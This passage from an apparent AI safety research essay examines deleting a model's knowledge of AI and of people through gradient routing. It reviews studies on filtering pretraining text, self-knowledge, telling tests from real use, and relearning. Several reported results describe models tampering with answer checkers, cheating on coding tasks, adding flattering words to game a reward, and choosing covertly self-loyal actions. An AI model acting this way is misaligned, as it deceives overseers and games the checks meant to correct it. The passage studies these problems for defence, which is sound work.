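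Fiction is hard to sort by keyword because stories about artificial beings are older than the vocabulary of AI. A keyword list can find "android", or HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but it would probably miss a golem or Frankenstein's creature, though both stories show how a manufactured being might treat its maker. Readers of Language Log's *The first conversing automaton* mention E. T. A. Hoffmann's "Automata" of 1814, which features a talking automaton called the Turk, and the rebellious robots of Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* Čapek's robots rebel much as people do, so a module trained on the play would learn about human grievances as well as machines.

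Computing text causes the opposite problem, since words like "agent", "model", "training" and "shutdown" are common in software manuals unrelated to AI. Routing all of it to the deletable parameters would be safe, but deleting them would then weaken the model's programming ability. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) gives an idea of how much. The researchers trained models only on text from before 1931, then showed them a few Python functions and gave them a hundred attempts at each of a set of programming problems. The models solved some, but only with one-line programs or small changes to the examples.

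Tice and colleagues' filter was much narrower and left basic knowledge of AI in place. The filtered model averaged 0.48 on seven benchmarks, and the unfiltered one averaged 0.49. However, none of the seven tests programming, where a loss would be most likely to show.

First-person writing such as letters and diaries can teach a model, without mentioning AI, what someone who writes "I was afraid they would find out" is likely to do next, and the model can use that knowledge when it speaks as an assistant. Such text belongs in the module for human behaviour, if anywhere, so deleting the AI module would not remove what the model learned from it.

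### Removing talk of AI from the training text

Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) warned in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* that training a powerful model to predict blog posts about powerful models with bad goals might make it more likely to adopt such goals. Proposed remedies included gradient routing and *conditional pretraining*, which marks selected text so that developers can later steer the model away from imitating it. One reader of the post suggested trying both on a small model fine-tuned on pessimistic documents.

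Other readers doubted that a model would stay ignorant of deception, because a sufficiently capable one would rediscover it. Turner replied that this missed his point, which was that reading "AIs deceive" might make a model deceive, whether or not it would eventually have learned that deception exists. Deleting an AI module could therefore be useful even if the model later worked out the missing facts, because it might still remove an expectation about how AI systems behave. Turner has also called the effect "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

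Tice and colleagues ran the closest controlled test. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer, higher-quality documents. The first was an ordinary baseline. For the second, they removed the text their list flagged and repeated other documents to make up the difference. The third and fourth trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving badly or well.

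They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the assistant is designing its successor and can either make the successor follow the official specification or make it loyal to the assistant's own values while appearing to comply. A language model had written the scenarios from articles and textbooks on AI safety. The synthetic documents covered only situations from the article-based scenarios, so the textbook-based ones test whether the effect extends to situations the documents didn't cover. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

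| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering lowered the rate by 14 points on one set and 18 on the other, so what the model had read about AI affected its choices. If routing put the same knowledge into deletable parameters, deleting them might well have a similar effect.

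Yet the filtered model still had definite expectations. With two options, guessing would give 50%, but it chose the aligned action 69% of the time on the article questions. It may have relied on the basic facts about AI that the filter left in, on the wording of the options, or on what it knew about how decent people behave. The formula for inferring an author shows how this last possibility would work. If a stands for the kind of character the model takes the assistant to be, then

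P(misaligned) = Σₐ P(a | prompt) · P(misaligned | a).

Suppose the model gives a weight of 0.6 to a rogue computer from fiction, which chooses the misaligned action 70% of the time, and 0.4 to a conscientious employee, who chooses it 10% of the time. The model then chooses the misaligned action 46% of the time. If deletion removes the rogue computer and the employee takes all the weight, the rate falls to 10%. But if half the weight goes to a castaway who would do almost anything to survive, and who chooses the misaligned action half the time, the rate falls only to 30%. These numbers are invented, but in any such mixture the effect of deletion depends on which characters take up the freed weight. A model that has lost its ideas about AI still has to predict what the speaker will do, and most of its remaining characters are people.

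The differences partly survived post-training. All four models were trained on the same 2.15 million sample conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model then chose the misaligned action on 34% of the article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also did better than the unfiltered one after post-training, possibly because it had learned more clearly which behaviour to avoid. Tice and colleagues also found that further fine-tuning on harmless data moved the models back towards their rates before post-training. This favours intervening during pretraining, as routing does.

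The exact numbers are uncertain. Each model took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, so the team trained only one of each and couldn't measure how much the results vary between runs. The questions also measure only which action a model prefers, so a model that prefers the aligned action might still know exactly how developers evaluate it.

The bottom row of the table weakens the case for deleting the AI module. Adding good examples worked much better than filtering, and it worked about equally well on filtered and unfiltered text. In an online discussion, Tice and colleagues said they didn't expect to recommend filtering out discussion of AI. A module that held everything the model knew about AI would also hold the good examples, so deleting it would remove their benefit. A developer could route only the pessimistic text to the module, but the restricted variant would then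 keep its factual knowledge of AI. Like Rathi and Radford, though, Tice and colleagues see a case for filtering detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

A commenter in the same discussion raised another problem involving *reward hacking*, or earning a reward without doing the task as intended. If a model finds such a trick during reinforcement learning and has never read about reward hacking, it may draw a worse lesson from being rewarded and be less able to correct itself. Filtering can't avoid this, because the model never had the knowledge. With routing, the developer could leave the AI module on during reinforcement learning and delete it afterwards, though the good behaviour might depend on the deleted module.

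### Facts that no document states

In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of invented chatbots, such as one that always answers in German, without any examples of the chatbots' answers. When a prompt then identified a model as that chatbot, the model could answer in German. This is *out-of-context reasoning*, in which a model uses information from its training data that the prompt doesn't mention. The models did this only when the training data described each chatbot in many different ways, and larger models did better.

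This is mildly encouraging for deleting a module. Descriptions of chatbots are easy to label, and a single description that the labeling misses may not be enough to change how a model acts. But news coverage of a well-known test would supply many different descriptions without a researcher's help, and current models are much larger than the ones in that study.

In 2024, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code. The model could then identify the city as Paris, although no training example contained the answer. Three distances are enough to locate a city, but the model had to combine them from separate training examples.

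The same could happen with facts about AI. The corpus might have no page saying that a developer tests its models with staged office emails, but one page might mention that the developer bought email software for a thousand employees it doesn't have, and another might advertise for writers who can invent believable companies. A classifier would probably leave both unlabelled. Absorption could still draw the combined fact into the removable parameters, but only if the units there switch on for pages about software licences and job vacancies. Treutlein and colleagues found that models make this kind of inference unreliably, especially smaller ones, so a routing experiment on a small model could make the separation look better than it would be in a full-size model.

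Models can also combine individually harmless training examples with what they already know and infer a much broader personality or worldview, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with Owain Evans, who worked on both studies. A developer who checks post-training conversations one at a time could therefore miss what a model can infer from them together.

Jan Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that models can describe tendencies they learned from data that never described them. They fine-tuned models to make risky economic choices or to write insecure code. When asked about themselves, the models gave fairly accurate descriptions, for instance that they took risks. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) summarises two later studies. In one, models that had become broadly misaligned rated themselves as more harmful, then as less harmful after retraining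 had corrected their behaviour. In the other, researchers trained models that had hidden triggers for unwanted behaviour to describe those triggers, even when the triggers were absent.

It isn't clear that these models introspect. Fine-tuning on risky choices might strengthen a general feature for risk-taking, which then affects both the choices and any description of the person making them. The description would then be accurate without the model needing a separate store of self-knowledge. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also rates the evidence that models understand their own situation as "conflicted", because a model may recognise a public benchmark from memory or describe its behaviour using a learned template. The study it considers strongest in method found that models failed such tests, but that study is from 2025 and is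 weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

Under either explanation, deleting a module trained on text about AI would probably leave this ability in place. If the ability depends on a general feature for risk, that feature also helps the model understand gamblers and investors, so the developer of an economics assistant would want to keep it. If the model does inspect its own tendencies, it acquired those tendencies during fine-tuning, after it had learned from most of the text about AI.

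Models also respond differently to text they wrote themselves. *Entropy*, which measures how spread out a model's predictions are, is

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible next token. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that post-trained models have lower entropy when reading their own text than when reading text by other models. The gap remained when every model played a pirate or a scientist, and entropy was lowest when a model read text it had written as its default assistant. Lower entropy doesn't prove that a model can use this signal to tell which text is its own. But if it can, the knowledge comes from its own habits of writing, and no label on pages about AI would catch it.

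*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides situational awareness into five levels: recognising that one is an AI, telling an evaluation from ordinary use, understanding one's own training, reasoning about how one's outputs affect one's future, and predicting one's own behaviour. Deletion should most damage the understanding of training, because papers and news reports state those facts openly. The ability to tell an evaluation from ordinary use is harder to remove. A chemist's request with tidy numbers and an unusually tempting shortcut may look artificial even to a model that has never read about AI tests, because it can learn what tests look like from text about human exams. Predicting one's own behaviour may not require any text about AI.

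### A self made out of people

The model that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford call talkie gives partial evidence of how a model represents itself if it has never read about computers. It has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. It did about as well as a matching model trained on modern text on core tests of language and arithmetic, which supports the idea that a model can learn English without learning about AI.

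In *Talkie, can you describe yourself in human terms?*, a forum user quotes talkie's description of itself as a man born in Virginia in 1856 who had studied law at Princeton, written several books and never married. This proves very little, because it is a single answer and the question included the phrase "human terms". But it matches Duvenaud's remark, quoted in Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data*, that talkie is "basically" unaware of being limited to that period.

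talkie is not a clean case. A classifier removed documents that seemed too modern, yet the model knows about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Levine and colleagues taught it to converse using etiquette manuals, cookbooks and guides to letter writing, but a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded its answers in the next stage. It then trained on conversations with another Claude model. They acknowledge that this shaped its behaviour, and an earlier version came out of the process answering in the style of internet lists.

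Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care over this stage. Their TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on books and records dated 1700 to 1913. In its post-training examples, every word of an answer had to come from a historical passage or a short list of common function words. One version was also trained on 30 longer dialogues, half from sources such as catechisms and Dickens and half from parliamentary debates, with a politician's words used as the assistant's. Such a model learns to answer questions entirely from people who answered them. Asking it what it is, in many wordings, would be an easy and useful experiment.

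Modern models also borrow from human life when they describe themselves. When Šekrst asked a post-trained model to write its own diary, it described a typical human day. Asked to write as a fictional AI, the same model produced AI-like content in 12 of 25 entries, so it could write that way but didn't by default. Šekrst also describes a 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, in which safety training made models less inclined to attribute minds to themselves and also to animals and natural objects. If one change affects both a model's view of itself and its view of other things, the two views probably share some mechanisms.

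Self-preservation is a more worrying case. A reader who replied to Turner cited evidence about which training passages had most influenced a model's answer about being shut down. One passage featured HAL 9000, but the reader thought another showed that the model understood self-preservation without any fiction about AI. That would not be surprising, since novels and news reports often describe people trying to stay alive. A developer could delete every story about a rebellious computer and still leave the model able to predict that whoever is speaking would rather not be switched off.

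*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that could be used to test how much the two modules overlap. For each of five self-conceptions, it uses 1,200 short dialogues in which a model answers questions about what it is. The dialogues never state or imply a preference, an intention or a value, and a separate model checked them for this. Any change in behaviour after this training must therefore come from what the model already associates with that kind of being. A developer could use the same method to train a restricted variant to identify as an AI. If its behaviour changed as much as the full model's, the relevant associations must be outside the deleted module.

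With one module for people and one for AI, as in the version of GRAM described earlier, the overlap would also be fairly easy to measure. Let Δ_A be the rise in loss on text in an AI's voice when only the AI module is off, Δ_H the rise when only the human module is off, and Δ_AH the rise when both are off. The interaction is

I = Δ_AH − Δ_A − Δ_H.

If the modules hold unrelated knowledge, the interaction I should be close to its value for an unrelated pair, such as virology and Lisp. If each holds a copy of the same knowledge, the model can use either one, and the damage appears only when both are off. Rises of 0.3 and 0.2 with each module off separately, and 0.9 with both off, would give an interaction of 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.4. A negative value would suggest that the AI module depends on the human one.

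In a comment on the 2024 post about gradient routing, another researcher suggested that Expand, Route, Ablate might help isolate a model's representations of itself and of others, and said that isolating them precisely is the difficult part. The researcher's team works on *self-other overlap*, which means fine-tuning models so that their internal activations are similar whether they reason about themselves or about somebody else, in the hope of making them less deceptive.

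The suggestion is sensible, but it conflicts with deletion if the developer also wants to remove the model's knowledge of itself or of others. Overlap training works by making the model's representation of itself resemble its representation of others, so the better it works, the more deleting one would damage the other.

Overlap would cause the most trouble for a model that keeps its knowledge of people but loses its knowledge of AI, the combination proposed earlier for tutoring. Such a tutor would have almost nothing but human characters to draw on. It might tell a pupil that it grew up in Massachusetts, or react to talk of replacing it like an anxious employee. For tutoring, it is probably safer to let the kept parameters learn from some plain, accurate text about what the model is, and to route only the details of how its developer tests it to the deletable parameters. A physics assistant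 with both modules off would have less material for building any character, but its kept parameters would still have learned how a person explains physics from lecturers' writing, including phrases such as "recall that".

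## Testing the restricted variant and what it relearns

A restricted variant might do badly on questions about people right after the deletion but recover the knowledge later, through further training or from its prompt. A good experiment would test for both kinds of recovery and include comparison models that differ only in how the forget set was handled.

### A matched comparison

All the models should have the same architecture and train on the same corpus, in the same order, for the same number of steps. The team should train each model from at least three random starting points, since a difference between two single runs could be due to chance.

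| Model | Treatment of the forget set | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Trains normally | How much a model of this size can learn |
| Filtered | Never reads it | The effect of not having the text |
| Loss-masked | Reads it without predicting it | What the model learns from context alone |
| Routed, all modules on | Trains the removable module | Whether routing harms the full model |
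| Routed, people module off | Same run, after ablation | The restricted variant |
| Routed, control module off | Same run, unrelated module deleted | The damage that any deletion does |

Loss masking needs a label for each token, while routing probably works better on whole documents. If the team compared masking by token with routing by document, it couldn't tell whether the method or the labels made the difference. It should therefore also train a routed model on the token labels.

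A fine-tuning experiment in *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why the control module matters. The team fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on arithmetic while trying to preserve its answers to science questions. In one version, they trained only the 800 weight matrices that a search had picked as most important for arithmetic, and in another they trained 800 matrices chosen at random. Both versions did better than training the whole model, but the search did no better than the random choice. Without the random version, the team might have credited the search with a benefit that probably came from training fewer parameters.

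With a control module, the team can estimate how specific a deletion is. Let s be the score on a social test and t the score on a technical one. Let P stand for the model with its people module off and C for the model with its control module off. Then

E = [s(C) − s(P)] − [t(C) − t(P)].

Suppose the model scores 70 on the social test and 60 on the technical test with the control module off, and 45 and 57 with the people module off. E is then (70 − 45) − (60 − 57) = 22 points, so deleting the people module mostly affected social knowledge. Points on two different tests aren't strictly comparable, so a team could use compute ratios instead.

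The control module should have as many parameters as the people module and learn from about as much labelled text. A subject like virology or Lisp could serve as the control for text about AI. No unrelated subject takes up as much of the corpus as people do, so the team would have to label only a small part of the text about people.

### Tests of knowledge about people

False-belief stories are the obvious starting point, but a model can often answer them correctly without reasoning about beliefs. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", and a model can say what she believes is inside by repeating the label. When Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent in a 2023 test, GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam believed it was full of chocolate, although she could see the popcorn. Larger recent models may well handle this change, but the small models in a routing experiment could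 easily make the same mistake.

The team could write every story in two versions, one with an opaque bag and one with a transparent bag, and give credit only when the model gets both right. A model that always repeats the label would then score zero, and one that guesses between two answers would score 25%.

Multiple-choice questions allow other shortcuts. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models by altering the internal activations, scores on multiple-choice biology questions rose surprisingly far, but scores barely changed when the models had to complete the answer without seeing the options. The researchers suspect that the attack brought out general tricks for choosing among options. Evaluators who use only multiple-choice questions could therefore mistake test-taking skill for surviving knowledge.

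A test should also include questions about what a character will do. In 2024, Yuling Gu and colleagues wrote very short stories, such as one in which a shopper picks up a closed tin of crisps that have gone mouldy. The models they tested usually answered correctly that the shopper was unaware of the mould, but were much worse at predicting that she would pay for the tin. A restricted variant might do the reverse. It could have lost the vocabulary of belief and still have the ability that worried Kumar and Garrabrant, which is predicting behaviour well.

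Their worry suggests a more direct test. The team could ask each model for flawed chemical procedures that a human checker will accept, mix these with sound procedures, and record what share of the flawed ones pass. This share estimates P(L | not G), the chance that a bad design looks good. The restricted variant should score lower than the same model with its control module off. If both score equally low, the deletion may simply have made the writing less fluent. This test needs a model that can write a plausible procedure, so it would have to wait for a fairly large experiment.

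### Tests of self-knowledge and of the subject to keep

The broadest test of self-knowledge is the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Rudolf Laine and colleagues published in 2024. It has more than 13,000 questions, which test, among other things, whether a model knows facts about itself, recognises its own writing, predicts its own behaviour and can tell a test from ordinary use. The best of the 16 models they tested, Claude 3 Opus, was far below the human baseline on some tasks. Models tuned as assistants did better on the dataset than the same models before tuning, but no better on general knowledge. That fits the evidence that a model learns much of its self-image during post-training.

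These scores are two years old and are a poor guide to current models, so a team should run the questions on its own ordinary model for a baseline. It should run them with and without a prompt that tells the model what it is. If the restricted variant fails without the prompt but does well with it, that one sentence restored much of what the deletion removed.

A small model will probably fail most of these questions whatever its training. The team could instead invent a developer and add to the corpus a few hundred documents describing how the developer tests its models, with only some of them labeled. Since the developer doesn't exist, the team would know exactly how often each fact appeared in the training data and whether the text containing it was labeled.

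The tests of the subject to keep also need care. Many school mathematics problems are about people who buy and share things, so the restricted variant may score lower because it doesn't understand the story, even if it can still do the arithmetic. A team can check this by writing each problem in two versions, such as one about Maria filling a bath and one about a tank filling from an inlet pipe. If the variant fails only the versions about people, it can still do the mathematics.

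The restricted variant should also be tested on vague requests, such as "Why is my yield so low?" Chemistry exam questions specify exactly what is being asked, but real users often don't, so a model could keep a perfect exam score and still become much less useful.

### When a small model shows nothing

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with four options each, so that guessing gives 25%. If a small ordinary model scores 28%, deletion can lower its score by only 3 points. The standard error of the difference between two such models is about

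√(0.28 × 0.72/1000 + 0.25 × 0.75/1000) ≈ 0.020,

or 2 points. Even if the deletion removed everything, the result would be hard to tell from noise. A careless reader might also see a score of 25% after deletion and conclude that the method had worked, when the model had hardly known anything before.

Rathi and Radford ran into this problem when they tried their medical exam questions on models with fewer than 1.8 billion parameters. The unfiltered models were too weak to show whether filtering had any effect. Models trained on ordinary web pages did poorly even at 1.8 billion parameters, so Rathi and Radford switched to educational pages. O'Brien and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models only until the models reached 50% on the public version of their hazardous-biology test, which left enough room for the score to fall.

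Educational pages would be a poor choice for an experiment on knowledge of humans, because they presumably contain less fiction and dialogue than the web as a whole. A team with a limited budget would do better to use a corpus rich in stories and a measure more sensitive than exam scores.

One such measure compares the probabilities of two endings in two contexts. The team could give the model the sentence "When her father came in, she looked at the", once after a passage in which the girl has lied to him and once after a passage in which she has not. The effect of the lie is

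D = log [p(floor | lie) / p(clock | lie)] − log [p(floor | no lie) / p(clock | no lie)].

If the lie makes "floor" six times as likely as "clock", and the two are equally likely without it, D is log 6, or about 1.8. A D of zero means the lie doesn't affect the model's prediction. This measure can detect tendencies too slight to change the model's answer. It also needs no calibration, because any constant that ablation adds to the raw score for "floor" appears in both terms and cancels out. The team would need hundreds of such pairs, covering many emotions and situations, and a matching set about physical causes to check that the model can still use context at all.

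### Further training

To test whether their Wikipedia models would relearn biology, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned them on an equal mix of biology and other articles. They updated every parameter and counted the steps until each model's biology loss matched that of a model trained on all the data. For comparison, they included RMU, which scrambles the internal activations of a finished model.

| Method | Steps to recover | Biology tokens read |
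|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM after ablation | 350 | 92 million |

The original corpus available to the ordinary model had about 137 million biology tokens. SGTM needed about two-thirds as much biology text, while RMU needed less than a tenth as much. SGTM's recovery looks more like learning the subject again than uncovering hidden knowledge.

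However, the SGTM model also had a higher loss on general text than the filtered models, and a worse model might relearn anything more slowly. To check, the team fine-tuned earlier checkpoints of the filtered models whose general loss roughly matched SGTM's. SGTM then needed about as many steps as the weak filter, and it kept a lead over the strict filter only for about the first 100 steps. Its biology loss also fell faster than the weak filter's at the start. Shilov and colleagues conclude that ablation had removed some of the biology only superficially, though most of it still took a long time to return.

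Roland and colleagues used much less data, fine-tuning each model on 512 sequences (about half a million tokens) from each removed subject and keeping the version with the lowest loss. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. Larger models recovered less of the removed knowledge, but the test was relatively weaker for them because their training corpora were larger while the fine-tuning set stayed the same size. Roland and colleagues expect that someone with much more data or compute could partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

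These experiments simulate a person deliberately retraining a model to obtain dangerous knowledge. For biological weapons, that person may have trouble finding good training text. O'Brien and colleagues note that a set of fairly harmless stand-in documents and test questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. But anyone who wanted to restore a model's knowledge of humans could use free text, such as out-of-copyright novels.

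Accidental relearning is probably the greater risk, because the developer controls the model and doesn't want to restore the knowledge. In biology, accidental relearning seems rare. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their filtered models on Wikipedia text unrelated to biological threats, the models' hazardous knowledge didn't improve over more than 10,000 steps, though the same fine-tuning quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a method similar to RMU. But almost any text a developer might use to update a chemistry assistant has some connection with people; for example, a forum thread about a failed reaction also shows how chemists respond to criticism.

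A team could measure this by fine-tuning copies of the restricted variant on novels, chemistry forums and chemistry papers, then repeating the social tests at regular intervals. The novels would show how fast the knowledge returns when someone deliberately tries to restore it. If the forum threads restored it nearly as fast, the developer couldn't safely update the model with them. The filtered and control models should go through the same training, because even a model that had truly lost the knowledge would learn something from novels.

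### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model doesn't have to remember a fact if the prompt contains it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. The questions were hard for non-experts to answer without the summaries, but the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant one, because they could still read and reason. Shilov and colleagues expect the same of SGTM but didn't test it.

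Explicit theory would be just as easy to supply in a prompt. A page on confirmation bias gives a restricted variant most of what it needs to define the term and apply it to a simple case. An assistant that can search the web could find the page without the user's help.

Describing a person's observed behaviour takes more than a page, but the restricted variant may not need a description if its prompt contains records of that behaviour. Suppose the prompt for a transit-planning task includes the auditor's last hundred decisions. A model with no idea what an auditor is could still learn that cheap designs with short reports usually passed. It would then have a crude picture of a person, and deleting the people module wouldn't prevent this, because the model could find the pattern with the same general reasoning it uses to find a trend in chemical yields. Researchers could measure how much the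 records help by giving the full model and the restricted variant 0, 5, 20 and 100 past decisions and having each predict the next. If the two do equally well with 20 past decisions, the developer would have to keep such records out of the prompt.

Self-knowledge is even easier to supply, since developers often begin a prompt by telling the model its name, maker and task. They could leave this out for a physics assistant, but it would be harder to hide evidence that comes up during the work, such as a tool called "model_sandbox" or a user who writes "you're an AI, so check this carefully".

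O'Brien and colleagues found a partial defence. When they added circuit breaking to their filtered models, the models failed the biology questions even with the answer in the prompt. But the defence failed against an attack that combined fine-tuning with putting the answer in the prompt. Circuit breaking also scrambles the model's activations whenever the unwanted subject comes up. Biological threats rarely come up, but people are involved in nearly every request, so using this defence to block knowledge of humans would disable most of what the assistant does.

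### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses sample conversations, would also expose the restricted variant to text about users and assistants. The conversations in Šekrst's study totaled about 0.6 billion tokens, twice the 300 million that O'Brien and colleagues used in their largest attempt to retrain a filtered model. The comparison is rough because the models differ and only some of the conversation text contains much information about people, but ordinary instruction tuning could plausibly restore more of the removed knowledge than a deliberate attack would.

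Nobody has measured this for a routed model, and Roland and colleagues think instruction tuning could either strengthen or weaken the separation. A developer could reduce the exposure by writing the training conversations in a flat style, with questions that are precise and technical and answers that don't apologise or refer to the assistant. The assistant would probably then do worse with real users' vague requests.

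The alternative is to keep routing during this stage. The best evidence that this can work comes from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. Its method, GRAFT, adds two sets of parameters to a frozen pretrained model, one to keep and one that can be removed. One experiment trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles that it could pass by solving them honestly or by tampering with the code that checked the answer. A detector caught only the crudest tampering, in which the model replaced the test with one that always passes.

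Penalising the detected cases taught the model to tamper in another way in about 26% of its attempts. With GRAFT, the full model used the crude trick in up to 38% of attempts, but nearly all tampering stopped after ablation. The share of puzzles the ablated model solved honestly was also about 16 percentage points higher than before this training.

A toy version with a 135-million-parameter model is closer to the problem of pleasing people. The model earned a full point for a correct answer, such as "A banana is yellow", and an extra tenth of a point for an emphatic word such as "actually" or "indeed". The detector recognised "actually" but not "indeed". When the researchers penalised the detected words, the model learned to use "indeed" all the time. Across six toy tasks like this one, GRAFT reduced the unwanted behaviour more than any other method tested, including forms that the detector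 missed. Flattery might follow the same pattern if a detector caught lavish praise but missed subtle agreement.

But the result may be specific to reinforcement learning. While the removable parameters are on, the model already earns its extra reward by the detected trick, so training puts little pressure on it to find a subtler one. A fixed set of sample conversations contains the subtle forms regardless of what the model does. The researchers also found only weak evidence of absorption. In exploratory tests, the gradients didn't separate between the two sets of parameters as clearly as in the Spanish experiment.

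GRAFT has also worked on fixed data, though with one training run per method. The researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on records of coding tasks. Half of the records involved cheating, and only a fifth of those were labelled. They tested the model on 99 new tasks with a prompt that told it to cheat. After ablation, it never cheated, while the original model cheated on about 30% of the tasks.

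This is impressive control of a behaviour, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the underlying knowledge. GRAFT leaves the pretrained parameters unchanged, and those parameters were enough for the original model to cheat when asked. The ablated model presumably still contains whatever made cheating possible and has learned not to use it. Similarly, routing during instruction tuning might stop an assistant from flattering its users without removing any of its understanding of what flatters them. Removing that understanding would require intervening during pretraining.

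### Whether the knowledge stays in its module

Further training can also change which parts of a model do a given job. Chen and colleagues followed this in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Before and during fine-tuning, they measured the effect I(e) that each connection e between components had on the model's answers, then added up the changes:

distance = Σₑ |I_after(e) − I_before(e)|.

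The important connections shifted considerably, even for a task on which the model already scored above 85%. Attention components shifted more than MLP components. The distance was 0.84 for attention and 0.57 for the MLPs when the team made a model unlearn hazardous biology, and 1.25 and 0.89 for a simple pattern-copying skill. Chen and colleagues suggest that skills depend more on attention and move easily, while factual knowledge is mostly in the MLPs and moves little.

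If they are right, biology and virology may have been favourable subjects for testing deletion. Tracking what a character wants through a story is more like a skill than a list of facts, so the computation behind it could move more during instruction tuning. GRAM would be especially vulnerable to this because its modules have no attention heads.

The comparison isn't exact, since Chen and colleagues searched for the important components in models trained without routing. A routed module has fixed boundaries, and while routing continues, labelled text can't train the parameters outside it. Without routing, those parameters can learn to do the module's work. A developer can check for this by deleting the module from copies of the model saved at several points during instruction tuning. Suppose deletion lowers the score on a social test by 20 points at the start and only 8 at the end, while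 the full model's score stays the same. The kept parameters have then learned to do much of what the module did. Anyone who monitors the module's activity instead of deleting it should repeat this check, because once other parameters can do the module's work, low activity in the module no longer shows that the model isn't using its knowledge of people.

### Teaching the model to decline

A developer might want the restricted variant to decline questions about the missing subject instead of inventing answers. A model may not need to understand a subject to recognise questions about it. Rathi and Radford's refusal training worked best on the model trained with medical tokens removed, which still answered everyday requests normally. The model trained on filtered documents did badly, refusing everyday requests almost as often as health questions.

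Their explanation is that a model can learn to refuse whenever it meets words it was never trained on. This also explains why earlier studies of toxic language found that models trained on less of it were harder to teach good behaviour. Toxic text consists largely of ordinary words, so a model can't rely on unfamiliar words to recognise it.

For self-knowledge, the medical result may carry over to technical questions about how developers train and test AI systems, as long as the removed text contained most of the specialised terms. It probably doesn't carry over to knowledge of humans. A chemistry assistant would know every word in "How do I make my sister feel guilty enough to lend me money?" To refuse that question while still answering "How do I make this mixture cool enough to crystallise?", the model has to recognise that the first is about manipulating someone's feelings, and the deletion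 was meant to remove much of the knowledge it would need to recognise this.

O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction. They suspect that filtering works durably on precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but poorly on tendencies such as toxicity, which a model can show without precise knowledge. What a model knows about ordinary human behaviour is imprecise and spread across many documents.

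The refusals could also bring back some of the deleted self-knowledge. A model that learns to write "As an AI, I can't help with that" has learned that it is an AI and that somebody restricts what it may say. A refusal such as "This tool answers chemistry questions" would teach the model less about itself.
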